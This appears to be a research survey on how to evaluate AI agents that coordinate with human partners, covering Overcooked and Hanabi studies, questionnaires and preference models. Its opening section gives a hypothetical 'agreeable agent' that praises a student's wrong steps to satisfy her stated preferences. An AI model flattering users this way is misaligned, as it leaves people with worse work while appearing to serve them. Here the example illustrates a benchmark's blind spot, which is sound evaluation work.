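All these tests treat satisfying the user's preferences as success. But "what the user wants" could mean what people say they want, what they choose when they have alternatives, or what improves their work, and these can conflict. People may not know what suits them, or may say they want to approve every step and then keep using the agent that doesn't ask.

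An agent can do very well on stated preferences by agreeing too readily. Suppose a student works through ten mathematics problems with each of two agents. She tells both that she wants a friendly tone, at most three sentences per reply and no unsolicited suggestions, all of which are on MultiSessionCollab's list. On four problems, she proposes a wrong first step. The agreeable agent praises the step and builds on it. The correcting agent takes five sentences to explain what is wrong, though she didn't ask for an explanation.

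| Measure | Agreeable agent | Correcting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which it followed all her stated preferences | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Problems she got right | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A test that scored only how well agents follow preferences would rank the agreeable agent first, and the student might also rate it higher. She might well choose it for the next session if she hadn't yet seen her marks, but choose the correcting agent if she had.

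MultiSessionCollab would detect the agreeable agent's failure, because it also scores the answers. It can score them only because its problems have known solutions. For an email or a holiday plan, the judge may have little except the stated preferences to base a score on. A more skilful agent could fit the correction into three friendly sentences, but a strict judge might still count it as an unsolicited suggestion.

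Overriding people's wishes whenever the agent predicts a better result is also a flawed policy, because the prediction may be wrong and the student may reasonably prefer to find her own mistakes, even if she loses some marks. Following someone's preferences accurately doesn't guarantee better work either, as the experiment with personalised coding skills showed. Researchers therefore need to measure all three targets separately. The benchmarks above cover stated or inferred preferences well, and in some cases the quality of the work, but none lets users choose which agent to keep.

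## Detecting adaptation in scores and actions

A team can score well even if the AI ignores its partner, because a capable partner can make up for it. In an extreme case from *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a version of Overcooked with scripted partners, some of which could do the whole job alone while others did very little without help. In four of the six kitchens, trained agents scored 40 with the most self-sufficient partners, but an agent that chose actions at random scored between 35 and 40. With the least self-sufficient partners in the same kitchens, neither the trained agents nor the random one scored above zero.

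People also compensate for agents. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the AI could do most of the work alone. The team's score stayed level over successive games, while people delivered a growing share of the dishes. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that always walked anticlockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen. People learned to go the other way, and the pair did well. The paper's own agent varied its route with the situation, but it got in people's way more often and scored slightly lower. The higher score in that kitchen came from people adapting to a predictable agent.

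To find out what the agent contributes, researchers look at its results across many partners, improvement over time with one partner, and records of who relied on whom.

### Results across many partners

Researchers usually summarise an agent's results across many unfamiliar partners by the mean and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. An agent that succeeds in 90%, 80% and 70% of games with three partners has a mean of 80%, a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a coefficient of 0.10.

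A low coefficient can come from a fixed agent, as the balanced cook showed, or from an agent that fails with everyone. In *NestRL*, Biswas and colleagues retrained the Generalist agent and raised its average success rate with simulated partners from 53% to 87%. Its coefficient nearly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.17, because it improved more with some partners than with others. Yet a success rate two standard deviations below its new average would be about 57%, still higher than its old average.

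An agent that adapts perfectly can also have very uneven scores. In the earlier example, the beginner's team could score at most 4 points and the expert's team could score 40. An agent that reaches both maximums has a coefficient of variation of 0.82, while one that holds the expert's team back to 4 points has a coefficient of 0. Dividing each score by the best response's score, as *ZSC-Eval* does, removes the unevenness caused by the partners' different maximum scores. In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues also report each agent's lowest normalised score with any partner, which shows when an agent with a good average fails with one partner.

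Chance also affects the coefficient. If an agent's true success rate is 80% with every partner and it plays 50 games with each, chance alone gives a coefficient of about 0.07, so differences of a few hundredths between agents mean little.

Researchers often treat a high average score as evidence of adaptation. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), an agent had the highest average returns across three sets of partners, and its teams with people scored 22% to 47% more than a rival agent's teams. The researchers conclude that it adapts to its partners, but a good agent that played the same way with everyone could have produced the same averages.

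Such an average is more informative if the partners need different things from the agent. *JaxAHT* (2026), which describes a software library for ad hoc teamwork, checked this for its test partners by training an approximate best response to most of them and pairing every best response with every partner. The best responses generally did better with their own partners than with others, which suggests that an agent needs several strategies to do well with the whole set. However, some of them may have failed with other partners only because they were brittle. Even when two partners behave almost identically, a small difference can make each one's best response fail with the other, though a more robust fixed agent might suit both.

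### Improvement over successive rounds

An agent that learns about its partner should do better in later rounds than in the first. In one of the *CooT* studies, 36 people played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents, and participants often said that *CooT*'s coordination improved as they played.

People improve with practice, so a team's score can rise even if the agent never changes. Researchers therefore need to compare the adaptive agent with a fixed one. If scores rise by 30 points over eight rounds with the adaptive agent and by 20 with the fixed one, the adaptive agent's learning accounts for about 10 points, provided that people learn equally fast with both. Researchers could also erase the agent's memory after the last round and have the same person play one more. The person would keep the skill they had gained, so a drop in score would show how much the team had come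 to rely on what the agent had learned.

If the partner can't learn, any improvement in score must come from the agent. Jing and colleagues kept each scripted partner's policy fixed for 100 games and subtracted the agent's average score in the first 20 games from its average in the last 20. They found almost no improvement, although they had trained the agents to learn from the history of play. Larger models and longer histories made little difference.

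A flat curve can have causes other than a failure to adapt. With the self-sufficient partners, the agents scored 40 from the start and may have had no room to improve. An agent that recognised its partner within the first few seconds would also have a flat curve from round to round.

Researchers can detect such quick learning by switching partners during a game. In an Overcooked experiment in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), the partner changed halfway through each game, for example to one that was faster at a different job. The researchers then measured how quickly the team produced soup. After a switch, an adaptive agent's results may dip and then recover. If the new partner is a program that doesn't learn, a lasting recovery is good evidence that the agent has adjusted.

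Many studies with people are too short to produce a curve. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played one game with each of six agents. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), participants played a single four-minute round with each of three agents. These studies can compare people's first impressions of the agents and the agents' first scores, but they can't detect adaptation that takes several rounds.

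### Who depended on whom

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas and colleagues examine the players' actions instead of the score. They describe each action by the conditions it needs and the conditions it creates, a notation from automated planning. Two actions by different players form an interdependent pair if

conditions created by the giver's action ⊆ conditions needed by the receiver's later action

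For example, a person passes an onion to an agent across the counter:

| Step | Who | Action | Needs | Creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Puts an onion on the counter | Onion in the person's hands, free counter | Onion on the counter |
| 2 | Agent | Picks up the onion | Onion on the counter, empty hands | Onion in the agent's hands |
| 3 | Agent | Puts the onion in a pot | Onion in the agent's hands, room in the pot | Onion in the pot |

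Steps 1 and 2 are an interdependent pair, with the person as giver and the agent as receiver. Steps 2 and 3 are not an interdependent pair, because the agent performs both. Steps 1 and 2 are constructive if they serve the goal and nobody undoes them. In this example, the onion must end up in a soup that the team delivers, the person must never get the same onion back in the same state, and the agent must not have already held it in that state. If the agent picks up the onion and puts it back for the person to take, the pair is not constructive.

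Putting the onion on the counter also counts as an attempt to cooperate, whether or not the agent picks up the onion. Biswas and colleagues can therefore count how many of a person's attempts the agent ignores.

The four agents tested were COLE (the agent from Li and colleagues), MEP, HSP and FCP. Each agent's developers had created a varied population of simulated partners, then trained the agent to score well with them. The tests took place in Counter Circuit, where either player can make soup alone, and in Forced Coordination, where one player's side has the onions and dishes and the other's has the pots and serving area.

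In the first test, a scripted partner in Counter Circuit kept putting onions on the counter for the agent. MEP ignored 76% of these attempts, COLE ignored 89%, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored nothing. COLE's teams averaged 0.6 constructive pairs per game, but would have averaged 4.4 if COLE had followed the partner's plan.

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. Almost two-thirds of the students had never played Overcooked. Biswas and colleagues had each participant play 16 one-minute rounds with the trained agents and answer six questions after every round. The averages were:

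| Kitchen | Agent | Score | Constructive pairs | Person's attempts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
| | MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| | HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| | FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Forced Coordination | COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| | MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| | HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| | FCP | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the agents took up at most 30% of people's attempts, and the score correlated only weakly (0.19) with the number of constructive pairs. When paired with copies of themselves in this kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's games had 10.2 constructive pairs and HSP's had 1.8.

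In Forced Coordination the correlation was 0.81, and Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score reliably indicates cooperation there. The kitchen's layout seems to guarantee this. Each 20-point soup requires the players to pass three onions and a dish across the counter, which makes four constructive pairs, or one for every 5 points. Dividing each of the four average scores in the table by 5 gives the number of constructive pairs to within 2%. The new measure therefore adds almost no information beyond the score in this kitchen, and is useful only where people can choose whether to cooperate.

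The share of attempts that the agents ignored is harder to interpret. A player can hold only one object at a time, so someone carrying an onion who wants a dish has to put the onion down. The measure counts this as an attempt to cooperate even if the person means to come back for the onion. The study also had no pairs of people for comparison, so we don't know how many of these onions a human partner would have picked up.

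In Counter Circuit, participants rated the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" 3.33 out of 5 on average, slightly but significantly above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues warn against relying on questionnaires because these ratings contrast with the low counts. But participants may have counted other things as a response, such as moving out of the way. They also rated the agents as more responsive in Forced Coordination, where the agents did take up more attempts. Biswas and colleagues don't report whether rounds with more constructive pairs got higher ratings, which would better test whether the measure captures what people experience as teamwork.

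### Dependence is not adaptation

More dependence isn't always better. Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the agents with an extra reward for constructive pairs. The agents learned to form more of these hand-overs, but their scores stayed about the same. Some participants also preferred to work alone, and an agent that suited them would not have moved their onions.

The measure also requires someone to write down the conditions that each action needs and creates, which takes judgement. Biswas and colleagues give a search-and-rescue example in which a nurse hands over a medical kit to free her hands, takes it back and then treats a victim with it. The hand-over was useful, but the measure would class it as a loop because the kit returned to her in the same state. They suggest adding a label such as "passed temporarily" to the kit's state, which solves this case, but only because they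 noticed it in advance. Listing the conditions for each step would be much harder for a task such as writing an email together.

Even a perfect count of cooperation would not measure adaptation to an individual. Suppose Ana leaves onions on the counter for her partner, while Ben sets his down briefly and comes back for them. A fixed agent that picks up every onion it sees would form many constructive pairs with both, though it would annoy Ben. An adaptive agent would learn to take Ana's onions and leave Ben's, so its count would be lower. To detect adaptation, a researcher would have to compare how the agent acts with Ana and with Ben in the same kitchen state, then check that the difference suits them.

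### AI stand-ins for human partners

Much of this evidence comes from games in which a program takes the person's place. A program can play thousands of games without tiring or learning, and researchers can switch it halfway through a game or train a best response to it. This makes programs useful for showing that an agent fails to adapt. If an agent ignores a partner that passes it onions throughout a game, it has failed to adapt to an obvious pattern, whether or not people play that way.

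Success with stand-ins is weaker evidence, because it may not carry over to people. Biswas and colleagues also tested their four agents with a program that had learned to imitate human players. The average scores in Counter Circuit were:

| Agent | With the imitation program | With people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 41 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 |
| COLE | 100 | 76 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 |

The agents ranked differently with the program than with people. HSP dropped from first to third, while COLE rose from a tie for last to first. Li and colleagues, who used a similar program, warn that its performance is limited by the amount and quality of the recorded human play. Scores with AI partners may still be useful for other purposes, since Siu and colleagues found that these scores predicted people's ratings of an agent better than the agent's scores with people did.

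Programs that learn to play without human data can be even less like people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) compares people with ordinary trained agents and with agents given human-like limits. On one of the controls, people made 0.9 inputs per second, the limited agents 1.6 and the ordinary agents 6.1. People scored 77 on average, with a standard deviation of 211, compared with 109 and 50 for the limited agents and 286 and 8 for the ordinary agents. The limits brought the agents' speed and average score closer to people's, but the limited agents' scores still varied much less. Simulated users in tests of language models also vary less than people do.

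Matching a stand-in's abilities to a person's doesn't make it play like that person. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) finds substantial differences between human play and play generated by a planning program with the same task and capabilities. People with the same capabilities also differed from one another. Some human behaviour is unlikely to appear in any stand-in. In many of the games that Carroll and colleagues recorded, for example, people hardly tried to make soup and mostly watched to see what the AI would do.

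## Asking people about their AI partner

A record of an agent's actions can show that it treats Ana and Ben differently, but they are usually the best judges of whether the difference is what they want. Researchers therefore ask people to rate their partners or choose between them. But most of the standard questions are about whether the partner was good, and a partner can be good without adapting to anyone.

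### Fluency, trust and workload

Fluency is how smoothly two partners' actions fit together. *Evaluating Fluency* (Hoffman, 2019) collects questionnaire statements for measuring it in human-robot teams, along with timing measures such as how long each partner is idle. People may value fluency even when it doesn't improve results. In a construction task that Hoffman describes in *Human-Robot Teamwork*, participants preferred a robot that acted in anticipation, although this led to errors and didn't make the work more efficient.

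Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, tested eight of Hoffman's statements on videos of a person and a robot working together, with the timing of their actions varied. About 50 people watched each set of videos. Most of the answers hardly changed. The clearest effect was on the statement that the team "worked fluently together", which participants agreed with more when the partners were both active for 49% of the time than for 28%. Their ratings of whether the robot was trustworthy or unintelligent did not change. An average over all eight statements would have hidden much of the effect. The participants were only watching, and someone who has to wait for the robot might notice its timing more.

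Questions about trust measure whether a person feels they can rely on the partner. A higher rating is not always better, because people can trust an unreliable partner too much.

To measure workload, many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. MIT CSAIL's *ActionSense survey* describes a version in which people also compare the factors two at a time and pick the one that mattered more to their workload. Six factors make 15 pairs, and the number of times a person picks a factor is its weight. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate time pressure at 80 out of 100, frustration at 20 and everything else at 50. If Ana always picks time pressure and never frustration, her workload is (5 × 80 + 10 × 50) / 15 = 60. If Ben always picks frustration and never time pressure, his is 40.

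A team may score well even when the person is working hard to cope with an awkward partner, and workload ratings can reveal that effort. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (2023) used similar questions to compare people who adapted to a helper agent with people who kept to a fixed strategy. But an agent that did all the work would reduce most people's workload without adapting to any of them.

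### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what researchers want it to measure. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid. Some questionnaires are published without evidence of either. According to HRI Scale Database's *Human Robot Interaction Workload Measurment (HRI-WM)* (2025), the 2010 paper that introduced a questionnaire on workload in human-robot interaction reported no measure of reliability or test of validity.

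The most common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to different items go together. If the items vary equally, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Researchers usually consider 0.8 good and 0.9 excellent. Alpha rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items are only moderately related.

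A high alpha also doesn't show what the items have in common. If people who enjoyed the game agreed with every favourable statement about their partner, alpha would be high, but the questionnaire would be measuring enjoyment. To test validity, researchers check whether ratings differ between partners that should differ, and whether they correlate more strongly with related measures than with unrelated ones.

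### Two scales for cooperation with AI

In 2026, Attig and colleagues published two questionnaires for rating a partner. People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate how their partner behaved in one piece of work, with items such as whether the agent "was dependable" or "was able to incorporate information I shared". The Teaming Perception Scale measures the feeling of being a team, with three items each on the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution. Answers to both range from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), and both have a version for human partners.

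Attig and colleagues tested the scales on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two AI agents. In the second, 182 people checked facts in encyclopaedia articles with four versions of a chatbot, one of which failed to do what it appeared to offer. In the third, 133 electric car drivers rated the Tesla trip planner only on the cooperativity scale, because Attig and colleagues thought it had too little agency to seem like a teammate.

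Attig and colleagues began with 15 cooperativity items, based on eight characteristics of a good partner in a theory of joint activity. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain why some answers were correlated. In the Hanabi data, a single factor explained about half of the variation in the answers. They dropped one item that did not fit well, about whether the partner could realise "that we had different approaches to achieving the goal". Participants were also less confident about answering this item than any other.

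Dropping the item makes sense for a scale of general cooperativity, but it was arguably the item closest to adaptation to a person. An agent has to detect that Ana works differently from others before it can adjust to her. Selecting items whose ratings correlate tends to remove items that measure something more specific than the overall impression. Researchers who want to measure adaptation would need several items about it, so that those items could form a separate factor.

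The final 14-item scale has an average alpha of 0.93, which corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.49. A single factor fitted the answers poorly for one of the four chatbots. The teaming scale works best with three factors. Alpha averages 0.91 for the items on the team, 0.77 for those on the partner and only 0.55 for those on the person's own contribution. The last figure is low partly because it is based on only three items. With 14 items as strongly correlated as those three, alpha would be about 0.85.

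The average Hanabi ratings were:

| Partner | Cooperativity | Team | Partner's contribution | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Agent with rules taken from human play | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

Scores on the cooperativity scale differ clearly between the two AI agents, but only slightly between the rule-based agent and a human partner. On the teaming scale as a whole, that second difference is not statistically significant. After the games but before giving their ratings, participants learned whether each partner was a person or a program, so some of the difference may reflect their opinions of people and programs in general.

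People gave their own contribution similarly high ratings with every partner. Attig and colleagues suggest that the game may force everyone to contribute, or people may like to think of themselves as cooperative. In either case, we can learn little about the partner from these items.

Both AI agents were fixed, yet their cooperativity ratings differed by 1.3 points. A researcher who replaced a poor fixed agent with an adaptive one and saw a similar rise could not attribute the rise to adaptation. The scale measures something that matters to people, but researchers need to combine it with a design that isolates adaptation, such as matched and swapped pairings.

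### Asking whether the partner adapted

Some researchers ask people directly about adaptation. In the *NestRL* experiment, Biswas and colleagues had 25 people rate the statement "The agent adapted its behavior to coordinate with me" after each round. Others ask about something that adaptation requires. In *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (2021), participants said whether they felt the agent had inferred their intention. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas and colleagues used a statement about responsiveness, which does not test adaptation because a fixed agent can be responsive.

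Ana can't reliably answer the direct question because she sees only how the agent behaves with her. To know whether it adapted to her, she would also have to know how it would have behaved with Ben. If it takes the onions she leaves on the counter, she may reasonably say that it adapted, even if it does the same with everyone.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combines ratings with better evidence of adaptation. Participants rated the paper's own agent as more adaptive than five others. It also had the highest scores and the lowest ratings for frustration and interference, so people may have called it adaptive because the games went well. But the researchers then compared what the agent did in the same kitchen state with different AI partners. It tended to put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, but with a less trained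 partner it tended to choose the other pot, which made sure that at least one soup would start cooking. This comparison shows that the agent's behaviour depended on its partner, which no participant could have seen from their own game.

People can also fail to report adaptation that happened. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 people chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For about half of them, a program analysed the person's last five messages before each reply and told the chatbot what style to use, such as casual and friendly. For the others, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". Participants rated how much the chatbot seemed to adapt its style to theirs. The chatbot with the fixed instruction scored 4.14 out of 5, and the adaptive one scored 3.74. Participants were also more satisfied with the chatbot that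 had the fixed instruction.

Brandt and Wang suggest that the changes in style made the chatbot seem incoherent, though they did not test this explanation. Alternatively, there may have been little adaptation to notice. On average, the two chatbots matched people's use of words such as pronouns and articles about equally well. The adaptive one's only advantage was that its matching didn't gradually decline over the conversation. A language model with a fixed instruction also responds to what each person writes, so participants may have been right to call it adaptive in the everyday sense. The experiment does show that designers can't assume people will perceive the adaptation they built.

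A better approach is for researchers to give Ana two versions of the agent, one with her own profile and one with Ben's, in random order and without labels, and ask which she would rather work with. She only has to judge the results, not detect adaptation, and the researchers can tell whether her preference has to do with fit.

### Choices and the Bradley-Terry model

Researchers often analyse such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a utility U, a number for how attractive it is. The chance that someone chooses agent X over agent Y is

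P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Ux − Uy)))

This has the same form as the Rasch model, with two utilities in place of ability and difficulty. If the utilities are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 0.7 gives about 67%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

The model lets researchers combine choices from people who met different agents. If X scores 0.7 above Y and Y scores 0.7 above Z, then X scores 1.4 above Z, and about 80% of choices between X and Z should favour X, even if nobody has compared them. But the scores only measure agents relative to each other. Someone who dislikes both agents can still strongly prefer one, so researchers also need ratings to find out whether either agent is any good.

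Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used this model in a game where a person and an agent intercept moving targets. Each participant played with two of five agents, which they knew by colour names, and then had to choose one. The researchers made the difference in utility depend on features of the games, such as the scores and how often the agent took a target that the person was pursuing:

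log-odds of choosing X = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in feature 1) + β₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

Each weight β shows how much a feature affects people's choices, and β₀ allows for a general tendency to favour the agent that comes first.

### When an average hides opposite preferences

Suppose half of a group strongly prefer agent X, with a utility difference of 3, and the other half prefer Y just as strongly. Overall, people choose X half the time, so a Bradley-Terry model with one pair of utilities for everyone estimates a difference of zero, as it would if nobody cared which agent they got. But only the divided group would benefit from giving each person their favourite agent, and it would benefit a great deal.

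Suppose also that an engineer tuned X to the people who prefer it, and Y to the others. Researchers could then tell the two groups apart in two ways:

| | Divided group | Indifferent group |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of X | 50% | 50% |
| People who make the same choice twice | 91% | 50% |
| Choices of the agent tuned to the person | 95% | 50% |

Asking each person to choose repeatedly works even if researchers don't know why people differ. With enough choices per person, they can fit a model in which each person has their own utility difference and estimate how much these differences vary across people. For adaptation, this variation matters more than the average. Researchers need only one choice per person if they record it as "matched" or "swapped" instead of "X" or "Y", but this works only if the engineer has tuned the agents to the right people.

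Mayer and colleagues had each participant choose between the same two agents twice, once after games with few targets and once after games with many. Someone who switched may have had no firm preference or may have preferred different agents in the two situations. The model also uses the same weights for everyone, so a weight near zero could mean that nobody cares about a feature or that some people like it and others dislike it.

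Average ratings have the same problem, since the average is 3 out of 5 whether everyone answers 3 or half answer 1 and half answer 5. In *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 32 volunteers rated an agent's instructions in 20 scenarios. Ratings varied widely for some scenarios, and the researchers found that the volunteers disagreed about whether the agent or the person should adapt. Publishing the spread of ratings with the average would reveal many such cases.

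An average over different qualities can be misleading too. The *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale* (2025) has twelve items on connection, such as warmth, and six on coordination, such as smooth flow. The overall score is the average of the two parts. A friendly agent that gets in the way could score 5 on connection and 1 on coordination, and an efficient but cold one could score the reverse. Both would get 3 overall, even though most people would clearly prefer one to the other.

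### Reducing errors in ratings and choices

The order in which people meet their partners can affect their answers. A mediocre agent may seem good after a terrible one, and people may remember the latest partner best. Suppose agent X has a utility advantage of 0.7 over another agent, and being first adds 0.3 to an agent's log-odds of being chosen. People then choose X 73% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Randomising the order balances this effect across the group, but not for any one person. To learn what one person prefers, researchers should have them try the agents in both orders. Attig and colleagues also recommend collecting ratings straight after each partner, because people may mix up their partners if they rate them all at the end.

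A person's general impression of an AI partner can influence all their answers about it. Attig and colleagues found that cooperativity ratings correlated at 0.74 with ratings of the partner's competence, as they expected. Cooperativity ratings also correlated at 0.57 with warmth and 0.53 with usefulness, where they had expected weaker relationships. They acknowledge that collecting all the answers in the same session may have strengthened these correlations. The team's success can also affect how people rate its members.

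Reversed statements help researchers spot people who agree with everything. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) paired a statement that the robot accurately perceived the person's goals with one that it did not understand what the person was trying to accomplish. Someone who agrees with both is probably not reading carefully. But someone can also reject the first and accept the second out of general dislike for the robot, and those answers will look consistent. To reduce the effect of a general impression, researchers can collect related ratings on different days, or ask about specific events they can check against the record, such as whether the partner used the onions the person left on the counter.

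People also use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana gives agent X a 6 and agent Y a 7, while Ben gives X a 2 and Y a 3. Both prefer Y by one point. If Ana had met only X and Ben only Y, X would appear to be three points better. Assigning many people at random to each agent makes this kind of error less likely, and a within-subjects design, where each person rates every agent, removes it. Asking people to choose between agents avoids rating scales, but a single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is.

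### Choices with consequences

People may choose an AI partner carelessly or out of politeness if nothing depends on the choice. Researchers can give it consequences by having people play another round with the partner they pick and basing their pay on the team's score. If people make several choices, researchers can select one at random and have them play that round, so any choice could count.

When people choose an AI partner with money at stake, their choice shows how they weigh enjoyment against results, which can't be learned from rating each separately. Suppose Ana expects to earn $3 with partner X and $2.50 with partner Y, but still picks Y. She is giving up 50 cents to play with the partner she likes better. Researchers could measure the strength of her preference in money by raising the bonus for playing with X until she switches.

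Her choice also depends on what she believes about the scores. If she wrongly thinks Y scores higher, she may pick it for the money. Researchers should therefore ask her to predict both scores before she chooses, or tell her what the two teams have scored so far. They could also offer some rounds at a fixed wage, where she has less reason to care about the score. If she picks Y for a fixed wage and X when her pay depends on the score, she prefers working with Y but expects to do better with X.

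## Experiments comparing team score with human preference

People sometimes prefer the partner with whom they score lower. How often this happens affects whether researchers can infer preferences from scores, which are easy to collect, instead of asking people. Two experiments with Hanabi and one with a game of catching moving targets compared score and preference directly.

### Two partners in Hanabi

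By 2021, researchers had built Hanabi agents with very high scores, but few had asked people what it was like to play with one. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the strongest rule-based agent, SmartBot, with the strongest learned agent. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote, and it averages 23.0 points with a copy of itself. The learned agent was trained by other-play, the method Hu and colleagues illustrated with the lever game. It averages 24.1 points with a copy of itself and 22.5 in cross-play. Because other-play is meant to prepare an agent for strangers, Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to like it more.

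Each of 29 adults played a practice game and then three games with each agent, in a session of about two hours. The order of the agents varied between participants. The study was single-blind, so participants didn't know which agent they were playing with, but the researchers could have known. Everyone received a $10 gift card and the highest scorer got another $50, so people had some reason to care about the score.

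The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but this does not show that the agents were equally good. People's scores rose by about 5 points from the first set of games to the second, with a standard error of 2 points. If the comparison between the agents was about as precise, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 3 or 4 points.

The preference was much clearer. After all six games, participants compared the agents on a 7-point scale. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Only their ratings of mental workload showed no clear difference, and their comments suggest that low workload with the learned agent was often a bad sign, because some people had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it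 away."

Some of the strongest preferences went against the score. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the learned agent, and nobody did better with it. All three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The participant with the highest combined total also preferred SmartBot. Their total scores over three games with each agent were:

| Participant | With the learned agent | With SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot |
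|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | Strongest possible |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | Strongest possible |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | Strongest possible |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | One step below the strongest |

These four people clearly preferred the other partner even though they had just done much better with the learned agent. Their scores don't show that the learned agent was the better partner for them, because they stand out only because their results were unusually good, and the luck of the deal matters a lot over three games.

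Across all the games, people's ratings of the team's play correlated with the score at only about 0.28. Their ratings of the agent's play and of their own play did not correlate significantly with the score.

### Experienced players and novices

The learned agent was especially unpopular with experienced players. Siu and colleagues split the participants into 19 experts, who rated their own Hanabi experience above 5 out of 7, and 10 novices. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly, but experts rated the learned agent lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and how well they and the agent understood each other. Most of these differences were larger than one standard deviation.

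A likely reason is that experienced players expect a hint to mean what it would mean from another experienced player, while novices have fewer expectations for the agent to violate. Other-play removes only some of the arbitrary conventions that develop in self-play. For example, some agents trained with other-play use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card, which no human player would guess.

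Siu and colleagues see further support for this in the scores, because experience correlated significantly with score only in games with SmartBot. That argument is weak, because the correlations were 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with the learned agent, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

Experts were better off with SmartBot, while novices rated the two agents about equally. This is an interaction between the person and the partner, but it gives no reason to assign experts and novices different partners, because SmartBot would have been a reasonable choice for everyone. The possible gain from personalising was therefore small.

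Mayer and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that people prefer rule-based agents to learned ones because they are more predictable. The study tested only one agent of each type, so it can't establish this. People may have disliked something specific to this learned agent, or liked something specific to SmartBot.

### Eight partners in Hanabi

Siu and colleagues tested a wider range of partners in 2025, with 241 people and eight agents, one of which moved at random. They again didn't tell people which agent was which. They also computed measures of each agent that required no human players, such as how varied its actions were and how well it scored with other AI agents, and checked which measures correlated with people's ratings.

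The correlation between a human-AI team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.35, so the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings (0.35 squared). Without the agent that played at random, the correlation fell to 0.20 and the share to 4%. Much of the relationship therefore came from the unsurprising fact that people score badly with a random partner and also dislike it.

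The random agent had an even greater effect on one of the measures computed without people, an agent's score with unrelated AI partners. Across all eight agents, those with higher scores tended to get higher ratings from people. Once Siu and colleagues removed the random agent, the score no longer predicted ratings. This is a serious limitation for developers who hope to test agents with AI partners instead of people. Scores with AI partners can help them reject a hopeless agent, but this measure did not help in choosing among agents that could play.

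The correlation for human-AI score is also hard to compare with the correlations for measures computed without people. Each of those measures has one average value per agent, which removes most of the luck. A human-AI team's score also reflects the person's skill and the cards they were dealt. Suppose people's ratings followed each agent's long-run average score perfectly, but only a quarter of the variation in individual scores came from differences between agents. The correlation between individual scores and ratings would then be only √0.25, or 0.5. So a correlation of 0.20 or 0.35 shows that one team's score predicts one person's opinion poorly, but it is weaker evidence that an agent's average score is unimportant.

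Avoidable blunders greatly lower people's opinion of an agent, which helps explain why two agents with similar scores can be very different to play with. A team can lose a life because a sensible gamble failed, or because the agent played a card that its partner had just told it was useless. Both affect the score equally, but the second also gives the person a reason to stop trusting the agent and perhaps to stop giving it hints. Siu and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that developers filter out an agent's obvious mistakes or penalise trust-breaking moves more heavily in training.

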